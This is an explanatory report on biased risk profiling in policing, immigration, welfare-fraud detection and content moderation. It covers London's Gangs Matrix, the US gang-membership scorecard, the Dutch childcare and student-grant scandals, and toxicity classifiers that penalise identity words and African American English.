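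After removing people from the Matrix, officers in some boroughs kept their names on informal lists of "gang associates" on their own computer drives. The force had set no time limit for keeping the data. Computer Weekly found no formal process for telling people they were on the Matrix and no mechanism for challenging a listing. Some people learned they were listed only when an employer turned them down or a council threatened to evict them.

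### From the enforcement notice to a replacement

The ICO found that the Metropolitan Police had breached five data protection principles, but it did not order the force to close the database because it considered the purpose valid. The BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reported that the force then removed 374 people. The Mayor of London's *Mayor’s intervention results in overhaul of Met's Gangs Matrix* (2020) reported that, over a year, the force had removed nearly 490 people with little or no evidence linking them to gangs. By December 2021 the list had shrunk to 1,933 people, about half its 2017 peak. About 65% of them were still in the green band, even though the force had been told in the mayor's review to concentrate on that group.

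Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK achieved more by suing over the Matrix, with help from the human rights organisation Liberty. The police settled in November 2022, a week before the hearing. Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) reports that the force admitted operating the Matrix unlawfully and breaching the right to a private and family life. The force also agreed that people could ask whether they had been on it. Suleiman had spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was listed, and learned that he was not only after he sued.

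The Metropolitan Police's announcement, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), calls the Matrix "an effective tool" that lacked the public's full confidence, and contains no such admission. But it confirms that the force had removed more than 1,100 people from the green band, 65% of everyone on the list. Removing them all at once would have been reckless if they had posed a serious threat, so the force was in effect conceding that it did not need to keep most of its list.

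The Matrix closed on 13 February 2024, more than five years after the enforcement notice. The Metropolitan Police now use the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people mainly on reports of crimes such as knife and gun offences, and also on some intelligence. The force states that it scores each person separately, does not add people because a friend or relative is on the list, and does not share the list outside the force. Scores from crime reports fall by a third every 12 months, so a report worth 90 points would drop to 60 after one year and 40 after two.

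This design makes the new list much easier to leave than the Matrix, where people had stayed for more than two years on average. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026), 1,632 people were on the new list on 3 July 2026. In the previous four months, 770 people had been added and 710 had dropped off.

The new list is still racially imbalanced. Officers recorded 62% of the people on it as black, while 45% described themselves as black and 15% gave no ethnicity. Ffrench and Whitfield, writing when the figure was 67%, acknowledged that the new tool was more systematic but called it racially discriminatory because the police could not explain the imbalance. Removing association as a reason for listing someone does not correct any bias in which crimes people report or whom officers record as suspects.

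### Eight points for membership

The Metropolitan Police declined to give Computer Weekly details of how they calculated harm scores. A form that the US government introduced in March 2025 is much easier to examine, because it lists every item of evidence with the number of points it carries.

President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The US Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) directed officers to detain and deport anyone who was at least 14, a Venezuelan citizen, neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and a member of the gang. Officers determined membership with a scorecard, the Alien Enemy Validation Guide. The memo describes everyone who met these conditions as "chargeable with actual hostility", so the finding of membership stood in for proof of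 a hostile act.

The scorecard has 20 items. A conviction under a law against gang activity earns 10 points, as does admitting membership to an officer. Taking part in crimes with members earns 6. Other items are indirect, such as tattoos that denote membership (4), gang hand signs (2) or living with known members (2). A score of 8 or more validates the person as a member. At 6 or 7, the officer must consult a supervisor and a government immigration lawyer before deciding, and at 5 or below the officer should not validate the person for the time being.

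Some of the weights are odd. The form assigns 2 points for doing business with the gang (money laundering is one of its examples) and the same for appearing in a group photo with two members. The memo does not explain how the department chose the points, and it gives no error rate.

In a hypothetical case, Luis, a Venezuelan who has committed no crime, rents a room in a flat with two workmates whom the authorities regard as known gang members. He posts a photo of the three of them at a barbecue, and officers watching the flat often see them together.

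| Evidence | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| He posted a photo of himself with known members | Symbolism | 2 |
| He is in a group photo with two known members | Association | 2 |
| Officers often see him with known members | Association | 2 |
| He lives with known members | Association | 2 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

Luis reaches the threshold, although all four items follow from where he lives and one photo counts twice.

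### Why the same fact should not count twice

Adding points is a way of multiplying odds. Suppose one in 100 men in Luis's circumstances is a gang member, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each 2-point item is three times as common among members as among other men. If the four items were independent, they would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, raising them to 81 to 99, a probability of 45%.

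But the pieces of evidence are not independent. Once an officer knows that Luis posted a photo of himself with his flatmates, his appearing in it adds nothing. Men who share a flat are also likely to be seen together and to appear in each other's photos, whether or not they belong to a gang. If the shared flat explains everything else, the evidence multiplies the odds by 3 only once, to 3 to 99. The probability that Luis is a member is then about 3%, but the form gives him the same 8 points as it would if the evidence were independent.

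A better form would count only the strongest item from each group of related facts, which would give Luis 2 points. A trained model can learn some of this correction from reliably labeled data, but it can also learn the same double counting, which is then hard to find among thousands of weights. With the paper form, a lawyer can at least see where the points came from.

The Department of Justice anticipated part of the problem. If all of a person's points come from the symbolism and association categories, the officer must consult a supervisor and the immigration lawyer before validating that person, even if the total is 8 or more. This rule would apply to Luis, but the officer could still validate him after the consultation.

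The rule also stops applying as soon as any points come from another category. In the documents and communications category, the form gives 6 points for messages that discuss business with known members "and/or are communicating with" them. Read literally, this covers a text to a flatmate about the rent. Those 6 points and the 2 for sharing the flat bring Luis to 8, with no duty to consult the lawyer. A supervisor would still have to approve the decision, as in every case, and could ask for more information or an interview.

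A tattoo can also be enough to validate a man without consulting the lawyer. If a police report identifies him as a member because of the tattoo, the report earns 4 points under criminal conduct and information and the tattoo itself earns another 4, even though the report adds no new evidence.

Tattoos are an uncertain sign of gang membership. The civil liberties lawyer Sarabia Roman (2025) submitted a border patrol bulletin from October 2023 to a federal court in *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*. The bulletin lists tattoos of trains, AK-47s and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of membership, but describes clocks, roses and Chicago Bulls clothing as typically related to Venezuelan culture and not definite indicators. The validation form refers to tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty" but does not list any, so the officer must decide which ones qualify.

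### How validated members become evidence against others

Seven of the 20 items depend on a person's contact with known members. The form does not define "known member", but an officer would have little reason to exclude someone the government has validated. Contact with each newly validated person can therefore count toward validating others.

Suppose officers validate Luis and then, in the same way, his brother Pedro. Their cousin Diego lives across town and has never met the two workmates. He gets 6 points for texting both brothers. He has also posted a photo of the three of them at a birthday party, which adds 2 points as a post and 2 as a group photo. Diego now has 10 points, more than Luis had, and because of the texts, officers do not have to consult the lawyer. Deporting the brothers would not lower his score, because the messages and the photo would still be on his phone.

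In label propagation, suspicion usually weakens as it passes from one person to the next, as it did between the shopper Mia and her sister Nora, but it doesn't weaken on the deportation form. Officers scoring Diego would treat his cousin Luis as a full member, even though Luis only just reached 8. If Luis's validation was a mistake, it would still count fully against Diego.

The form has no items that lower a score. It subtracts no points for a steady job, a clean record or friendships with people the authorities trust, although such links would have cleared Mia. A footnote adds that 5 points or fewer "is not a finding that an alien is not an Alien Enemy", and that officers may reopen the decision when new information arrives. This is logical, because a low score may only mean that nobody has looked closely. But the authorities can then confirm people as members and never confirm anyone as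 innocent, so the list of known members grows unless somebody outside the process corrects it.

The form's time limit is weak. At least one scoring category must involve conduct, or information received, within the past five years. The rest of the evidence can be any age, and an old event can count as recent if an informant reports it now. London's new assessment, by contrast, reduces the weight of each old crime report.

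### The deportations and the courts

The original guidance, dated 14 March 2025, gave people no hearing, appeal or judicial review. That weekend the government flew 238 Venezuelans whom it accused of gang membership to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. A Miami Herald report among Sarabia Roman's exhibits describes relatives recognising some of them in a video that the Salvadoran government released. The families of three men denied any gang ties, and two of the families said their relatives had never been charged with a crime anywhere. The US government had previously accused one of the three of links to Tren de Aragua.

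The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the deported men "heinous monsters" who could no longer threaten Americans. The administration published no evidence against them at the time, and the immigration authorities did not answer the Herald's questions about how they chose whom to deport. Relatives' denials are not strong evidence either, since families may not know about a family member's gang ties or may want to protect him. But without the completed forms, nobody outside the government could tell whether a man had been deported because of a gang conviction or because of whom he lived with.

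On 7 April 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that people facing removal under the Act must receive notice in time to challenge it in court. They had to bring the challenge through a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to review whether a detention is lawful. Four days later the Department of Justice amended its guidance to require officers to have the notice read out in a language the person understood, leave a copy, and allow a reasonable time for a petition. It kept the 8-point threshold. In May the Supreme Court held in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest the removal, was not enough. In July El Salvador sent the imprisoned Venezuelans to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

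Neither Supreme Court ruling decided whether the scorecard was a sound way to identify gang members. A judge hearing a habeas petition can ask whether four of a man's points came from one photograph, but his lawyer must first know that they did. The notice attached to the original guidance told people that officers had found them to be members but did not list the scored items.

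## Dutch benefit-fraud checks: judged by childcare agency, nationality and distance from home

For years the Dutch tax authority treated parents as suspects just because they used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. The authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and a dishonest agency can help many families make false claims. When officials suspected an agency, they stopped the allowances of whole groups of its customers and demanded their paperwork.

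### The CAF 11 case

In 2013 the authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. In the CAF 11 case, it acted against 232 families who used one childcare agency. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), investigators consulted the fiscal police and prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. The authority still treated the agency's customers as a suspect group.

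Senior officials knew that this approach could harm innocent parents. In 2015 they noted a "dilemma" about checking groups of parents who were "80% wrong/20% correct", meaning that about a fifth had done nothing wrong. They planned to raise it with politicians. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. The inquiry found no figures to support the ratio. If it had been right for CAF 11, about 46 of the 232 families would have been innocent.

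The authority counted any mistake as a wrong claim, including a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay part of their own contribution, so even if 80% of the claims were wrong, that would not mean 80% of the parents had committed fraud. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs wrote in a project proposal that the contracts or timesheets of most childminder agencies contained inaccuracies. If 70% of parents had a mistake somewhere in their files, whichever agency they used, checks on a suspected agency would find that 70% of its customers had made wrong claims. This would seem to confirm the suspicion, but checks on an honest agency would find the same. The authority could have discovered this by also checking parents from a few randomly chosen agencies.

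A parent who made a mistake had to repay the whole year's allowance, including money already spent on childcare. A parent who had received €12,000 and forgotten a signature could owe all of it, which meant paying €500 a month under the standard two-year plan. Parents who could not afford that could ask for a personal plan, but the authority rejected about two-thirds of these requests for malice or gross negligence, often without a second official reviewing the decision. One common reason was that the parent had reported late that the childcare had stopped.

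The law did not require such severity. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that the authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the mistake, and called the all-or-nothing reading "arguable". The authority chose that reading anyway, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, let it stand. Officials then told ministers that they had no legal alternative because of the court's rulings. The authority also had a financial reason to continue, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

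The National Ombudsman exposed the CAF 11 case in August 2017. A coordinator in the benefits department had argued for compensating the parents in March of that year, but nobody told the responsible state secretary. The state secretary's successor treated the case as an isolated failure until 2019, when it emerged that the authority had done the same to other groups. In November 2019 an official advisory committee concluded that the group approach in CAF 11 involved institutional bias, and the government ended the all-or-nothing rule in December.

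By then the authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Some of those families may have had other problems, so the figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

### Nationality in the tax authority's risk model

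The authority also used a self-learning model to decide which applications staff should check by hand. According to the Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

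Citizenship had some bearing on entitlement, because foreign nationals must be living in the country lawfully to qualify, but the authority could have checked residence status directly. Citizenship might also have improved the model's predictions without indicating fraud. Suppose parents who are less fluent in Dutch are more likely to leave out a document. Staff mark their applications as incorrect, and the model learns to associate foreign nationality with incorrect applications. It then selects more foreign parents for checks, where staff find more missing documents. The authority would be reading predictions of paperwork errors as warnings of fraud.

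The tax office admitted that it had also subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had a second nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

### The FSV blacklist

The tax authority recorded suspicions in a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, or "fraud signalling facility"), which it used from 2013 until February 2020. The database listed about 270,000 people, some because of a tip-off or an unusual tax return, and others because another public body had asked the tax authority for information about them. Thousands of tax employees could consult it.

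Parliament had left blacklists out of its 2020 inquiry, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the FSV database and fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022. It found that FSV had no legal basis and was poorly secured, and that the tax authority had kept incorrect and outdated entries for too long. Staff also had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance.

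Officials could refuse someone a payment plan or debt settlement because of an FSV entry, even if the original suspicion was unrelated and nobody had ever established fraud. Suppose a municipality asks the tax authority about Samira's income, is satisfied with the answer and closes its file, but her FSV entry remains. Three years later she falls behind on a tax bill and applies to settle her debts. An official sees the entry and refuses, and her arrears grow. The next official finds an old suspicion, a refusal and a large debt, and may treat them as three separate warning signs, although it all began with a routine question.

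Administrative records entrench suspicion here. Each official treats an earlier official's suspicion as evidence, and the consequences of the first decision make the next one look better justified. Unlike the cycle in the US deportation scorecard, this one needs no new contact with suspects. To break it, the municipality would have had to report that it had found nothing wrong, and the tax authority would have had to delete the entry. Samira could not ask for this because she did not know the list existed.

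### Why DUO suspected students who lived near their parents

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, which tempts some to register at another address while still living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants, scored every recipient of the larger grant for the risk of doing this.

A student registered at an address near their parents may really live there or may have registered falsely, and DUO would have the same address on file in either case. Living close to one's parents seemed a reasonable warning sign because a student who rents a room 500 metres from home pays a lot for little gain, and a false registration is easy to arrange with an aunt or a neighbour. Officials had looked for families who registered their children at each other's addresses. But a student may also move in with a grandmother round the corner because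 there is no space at home.

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("preventing bias"), a study that DUO commissioned, gives the formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R2 comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance to their parents' address. R3 depends on how long the student has lived away from home and on whether DUO's record of the student's age matches the municipal one. Scores run from 0 to 180, and 60 or more counts as high risk. If R2 and R3 add up to 60, a student at the lowest vocational levels scores 72 (1.2 × 60) and is classed as high risk, while a research university student of the same age, living equally far from their parents and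 with the same R3, scores only 48 (0.8 × 60).

DUO and several municipalities had developed these criteria by 2010, mostly from experience and common sense. The weights came from a study of 934 students, and nobody recorded how the researchers had chosen the students. If investigators already suspected those students, the weights would reproduce their suspicions. After the childcare scandal, DUO reviewed the profile only for direct discrimination and found none, because origin was not one of the criteria.

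Staff then counted distance a second time when they chose whom to visit. They worked down the list from the highest risk scores, with instructions to select students registered near their parents. Students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Staff could also see each student's name. They skipped student houses, where checks on 366 students in 2013 had found little misuse. That was sensible, but it meant that more of the visits went to students who lodged with families.

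### How the checks fell on students with a migration background

DUO had no data on students' origins. For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Statistics Netherlands supplied group totals for 2014 on students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was.

| Group | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
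| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing. The profile produced part of this gap because these students were more often in vocational education and more often lived near their parents. Staff widened the gap, since among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and pointed out that the instructions and the exemption for student houses could have widened the gap.

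DUO could have noticed a warning sign without any data on origin. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, used a program that repeatedly splits students into clusters by education, age and distance to find groups that the profile treats differently. In one cluster 50% of students were high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The program was bound to find such a cluster, because it sorted students by the same three features that determined their scores. Linking the cluster to origin still required the data from Statistics Netherlands, which showed that an estimated 41% of its students had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other two.

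The table also complicates the charge of bias, because visits to students with a non-European background found misuse about 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the group's large share of misuse cases mostly to excessive checking. More visits produce more cases, but they do not by themselves raise the share of visits that find misuse. Misuse may have been more common in this group, staff may have had better grounds for choosing these students, or investigators may have judged them more harshly. The available data cannot separate these explanations.

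Students who misused the grant were far more likely to be caught if they had a non-European background. In a random sample, 3.6% of recipients were misusing the grant. If that rate was the same in every group, DUO caught about 54% of the cheats with a non-European background and about 2% of the others. If misuse was twice as common among students with a non-European background, the figures would be about 33% and 3%.

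### Testing the profile against random checks

Risk selection found far more misuse per check than random sampling. In 2014, 38.9% of the students DUO selected were misusing the grant, compared with 3.6% in that year's random sample. (The table implies 44%, probably because it leaves out selected students whom investigators could not visit.) In 2019, selection found misuse in 35.3% of cases, compared with 3.8% in the 2017 random sample. DUO's process also disturbed fewer than two honest students for every cheat it found, compared with about 27 for random checks.

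Mistakes in the findings would not overturn this result. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four of their court cases against DUO. Even if a quarter of all misuse findings were wrong, the 2014 figure would still be 29%.

But the 38.9% success rate reflects the whole selection process, and the profile can account for only part of it. About 17% of recipients were rated high risk. Even if that group had included every cheat in the country, only about 21% of its members would have been cheating, so visits to high-risk students picked at random would have succeeded at most 21% of the time. The rest must have come from the ranking within the group and from what staff saw in the files. For instance, staff looked for students registered in buildings that were not homes, or in a small flat with several elderly people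 living alone. Those facts relate much more directly to a student's living arrangements than the distance to the parents does.

DUO's ordinary visits had the problem of selective labels, so it needed random checks to find out whether each feature helped. Algorithm Audit tested the features separately on the random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Distance had some predictive value, mainly in certain ranges such as under 1 km, 2 to 5 km and over 50 km. Age had no detectable predictive value. Education made a significant difference in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent a basis for profiling.

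These tests were weak because, at the reported rates, the samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so a real effect of age could easily have gone undetected. The 2017 sample also consisted entirely of vocational students, so it could not be used to repeat the comparison with university students. The samples show that DUO lacked the evidence to justify using age and education, but they do not prove that these criteria were useless.

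The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a letter from the minister to parliament, states that distance seemed to predict misuse only among students in higher education. From 2015, new students in higher education no longer received the grant, so DUO was then mostly checking vocational students, for whom none of the three features had proved a reliable predictor of misuse.

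A larger random sample could have settled much of this. If 6% of students with a non-European background misused the grant and 3% of the others did, a random sample of about 2,500 students would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DUO visited more students than that in 2014 alone. It could have built this sample over time by reserving some visits each year for random checks while continuing to target the rest.

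Risk selection does not always beat random checks by so much. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2023) describes a far more elaborate model that Rotterdam used to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model's inputs included the length of a person's last romantic relationship and how often they had emailed the city. The investigation found that the model performed little better than random selection.

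### The SyRI ruling and the limits of disclosure

SyRI was a national system that combined records such as tax, benefits, debt and housing data to flag people for possible fraud. Citizens could not examine it. The authorities had used it only in what they called problem neighbourhoods, so a person's address determined whether the system checked them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

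The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. However, the state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked and people could not defend themselves against a score. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would link suspicion to low income or a migration background, but without the model it could not establish that this had happened. The government did not appeal. Algorithm Audit considers the ruling relevant whenever public bodies exchange data to look for misuse.

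DUO's case suggests that bias in published criteria can go unnoticed until someone looks at who is affected. Its three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about possible bias in the early years. The problem came to light in 2023, after journalists asked lawyers about their clients and learned that 367 of 376 students accused of misuse had a migration background.

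### Compensation and reform by 2026

The government stopped DUO's risk selection in June 2023 and apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. The data protection authority later found the profiling unlawful because the criteria had no objective justification, Computable reported. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination. Dutch equal-treatment law gives less protection against socio-economic discrimination. In a written answer to the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), the government conceded that education type had not been a justified criterion, but noted that the Equal Treatment Act does not cover it.

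In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use the evidence from one student's check because a discriminatory process had selected the student. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled DUO's decision. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science expected to lose similar cases and decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. It expected about 10,000 students to benefit, and Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the compensation plan at €61 million. The minister acknowledged that the money would also go to students who had cheated deliberately.

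Since June 2023 DUO has picked students for checks at random, exempting some vulnerable groups. The ministry has said it wants to design an effective and unbiased new method. Random checks give students an equal chance of a visit and would provide the outcome data that the old profile lacked, though they find much less misuse per visit.

Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that many other public bodies have developed frameworks for identifying and preventing bias. In February 2026, headlines in NL Times' *benefits scandal* coverage reported that the Dutch police had stopped using CAS, their crime-prediction algorithm, and that a well-meant pause in collecting tax debts had left victims of the childcare scandal in more trouble.

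Compensation for the childcare scandal has also gone to parents who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could not determine the number without reassessing every file. When the recovery operation began, officials widely assumed that the tax authority's records of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government decided to believe parents who said they had never received a letter. That was fairer than holding parents responsible for gaps in the state's archive, but it meant the government could not reliably tell who had been a victim.

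## Content moderation: identity words and group names read as threats

A single word in a social media post can be treated as a warning sign, just as the Dutch student grant agency treated an address near a student's parents. Platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they use text classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break the rules. A classifier can only compare a post's wording with earlier posts, so a word that often appears in abuse becomes a co-occurrence feature, even if it is not an insult.

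### How a classifier learns that a word is hostile

Researchers at Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, 100,000 of them would divide as follows.

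| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 | 57.6% |
| Does not contain "gay" | 9,312 | 90,188 | 99,500 | 9.4% |
| Total | 9,600 | 90,400 | 100,000 | 9.6% |

Suppose a simple classifier that only counts words scores the sentence "I am a gay man", and the other four words are equally common in toxic and harmless comments. Those four words leave the estimated probability that the comment is toxic at 9.6%. "Gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so it raises the estimate to 58%. "I am a tall man" would stay at about 10%. A site that removes everything above 50% would delete only the first sentence.

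The 58% figure accurately describes the data, and a rule that removed every comment containing "gay" would have higher precision than many of the systems described so far. But it would also delete all 212 harmless comments that use the word. Those are only 0.2% of all harmless comments, so the site's overall false positive rate would still look excellent.

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual". These figures reflect which groups people attack on Wikipedia, but a classifier that learns from them will penalise members of those groups for describing themselves.

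Jigsaw's classifier was a neural network that could, in principle, take context into account, but it still gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Dixon and colleagues explain that the training data contained too few harmless uses of "gay", so the network could rely on the word alone and rarely be wrong.

### Swapping one identity word for another

To isolate the effect of a word, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted different identity words into each. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the word, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. It is a counterfactual test: only one word changes, so any change in the score must come from that word. The researchers then measured

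gap = the sum, over all identity words, of |false positive rate for that word − overall false positive rate|

An unbiased classifier would have a gap of zero. The original classifier's gap was 74.1, a total that is only possible if it covers all ten training runs. With about 50 words, that means a typical word's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points.

Outsiders can run word-swap tests on a company's classifier with little effort and without knowing who wrote the posts. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) put celebrities' names into the sentence "I hate ___" and found toxicity scores from 0.69 for Rihanna to 0.90 for Justin Timberlake. A site that removed posts scoring above 0.75 would remove the sentence about Timberlake but leave up the same sentence about Rihanna.

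The tests can only find bias that testers think to look for, and their sentences are short and artificial. A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), therefore used 450,000 real comments that annotators had labeled with the identities mentioned in them. Swapping single words also cannot reveal bias against a whole way of speaking.

### African American English

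African American English is a dialect spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity-scoring service. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, a score of 95%.

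Sap and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, two collections of labelled tweets that many researchers were using to build hate speech classifiers. One had about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet from its vocabulary, then trained a classifier on each collection and compared the errors.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
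|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Smaller collection: non-offensive tweets rated "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Larger collection: non-abusive tweets rated "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets. This is probably because raters had labelled most tweets in the dialect offensive, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "offensive" will usually match their labels.

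The real error rates may be even higher, because the table counts the raters' labels as correct, even where a rater who did not know the dialect labelled a friendly greeting offensive.

Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, it gave tweets by African Americans a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white people. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so treating the gap as evidence of bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data, including the smaller of Sap's two collections, which Davidson and Weber had helped create.

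*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes examined tweets by prominent American drag queens. A toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A system that scores vocabulary can easily make this mistake, because drag queens often use mock insults among friends and white nationalists can express contempt in polite language.

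### Correcting the training data

Dixon and colleagues addressed the imbalance by adding harmless examples. In the table of 100,000 comments, 288 of the 500 comments containing "gay" are toxic. Reducing that share to the normal 9.6% would take 2,500 more harmless comments, for a total of 3,000. The researchers took their examples from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and raters agreed for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. They also matched the examples by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 examples across all the identity words and, as a control, trained another classifier with 4,620 random extracts.

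| | Original | Random extracts added | Balanced examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rates | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

Balancing reduced the gap by 29% with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The random extracts did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

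Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, reweight the existing examples instead of collecting new text. If each toxic comment with "gay" in the table counted as one-sixth of a comment and each harmless one as 2.13, there would be 48 toxic and 452 harmless comments, or 9.6% toxic again. They report that this reduces bias without significantly harming the classifier's performance on other text. Both remedies need a list of identity words, so neither would help much with a dialect.

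For dialect, the labels themselves need correcting. When Sap and colleagues asked raters whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked raters to consider the author's likely race. Such instructions are easy to add, but three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study which found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

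### Models that read context

A more ambitious remedy is a model that interprets each word using the words around it. Google's language model BERT was an early example. It improved on word counting, but *SS-BERT* (2021) cites an investigation that found a BERT-based classifier still gave identity words too much weight and neglected their context.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier of this kind. Its average scores for African American English were 1.8 times as high as those for standard American English on toxicity, and 8.8 times as high on "identity hate". These ratios don't measure how many posts a site would wrongly remove. If the average identity-hate score rose from 0.1% to 0.88%, for example, few posts would cross any sensible threshold. Ghimire similarly argues that the threshold people choose turns a biased score into discrimination.

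Platforms are now replacing such classifiers with large language models, which apply a written policy to each post. Jigsaw is retiring Perspective API. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether this approach can handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. They tested four systems built for moderation, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's LlamaGuard 3, and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the community concerned labelled each post.

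None of the eight systems reliably agreed with the communities' judgement, and all did worst on language that black communities had reclaimed. Whether a system was built for moderation made little difference. Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This worked only for systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

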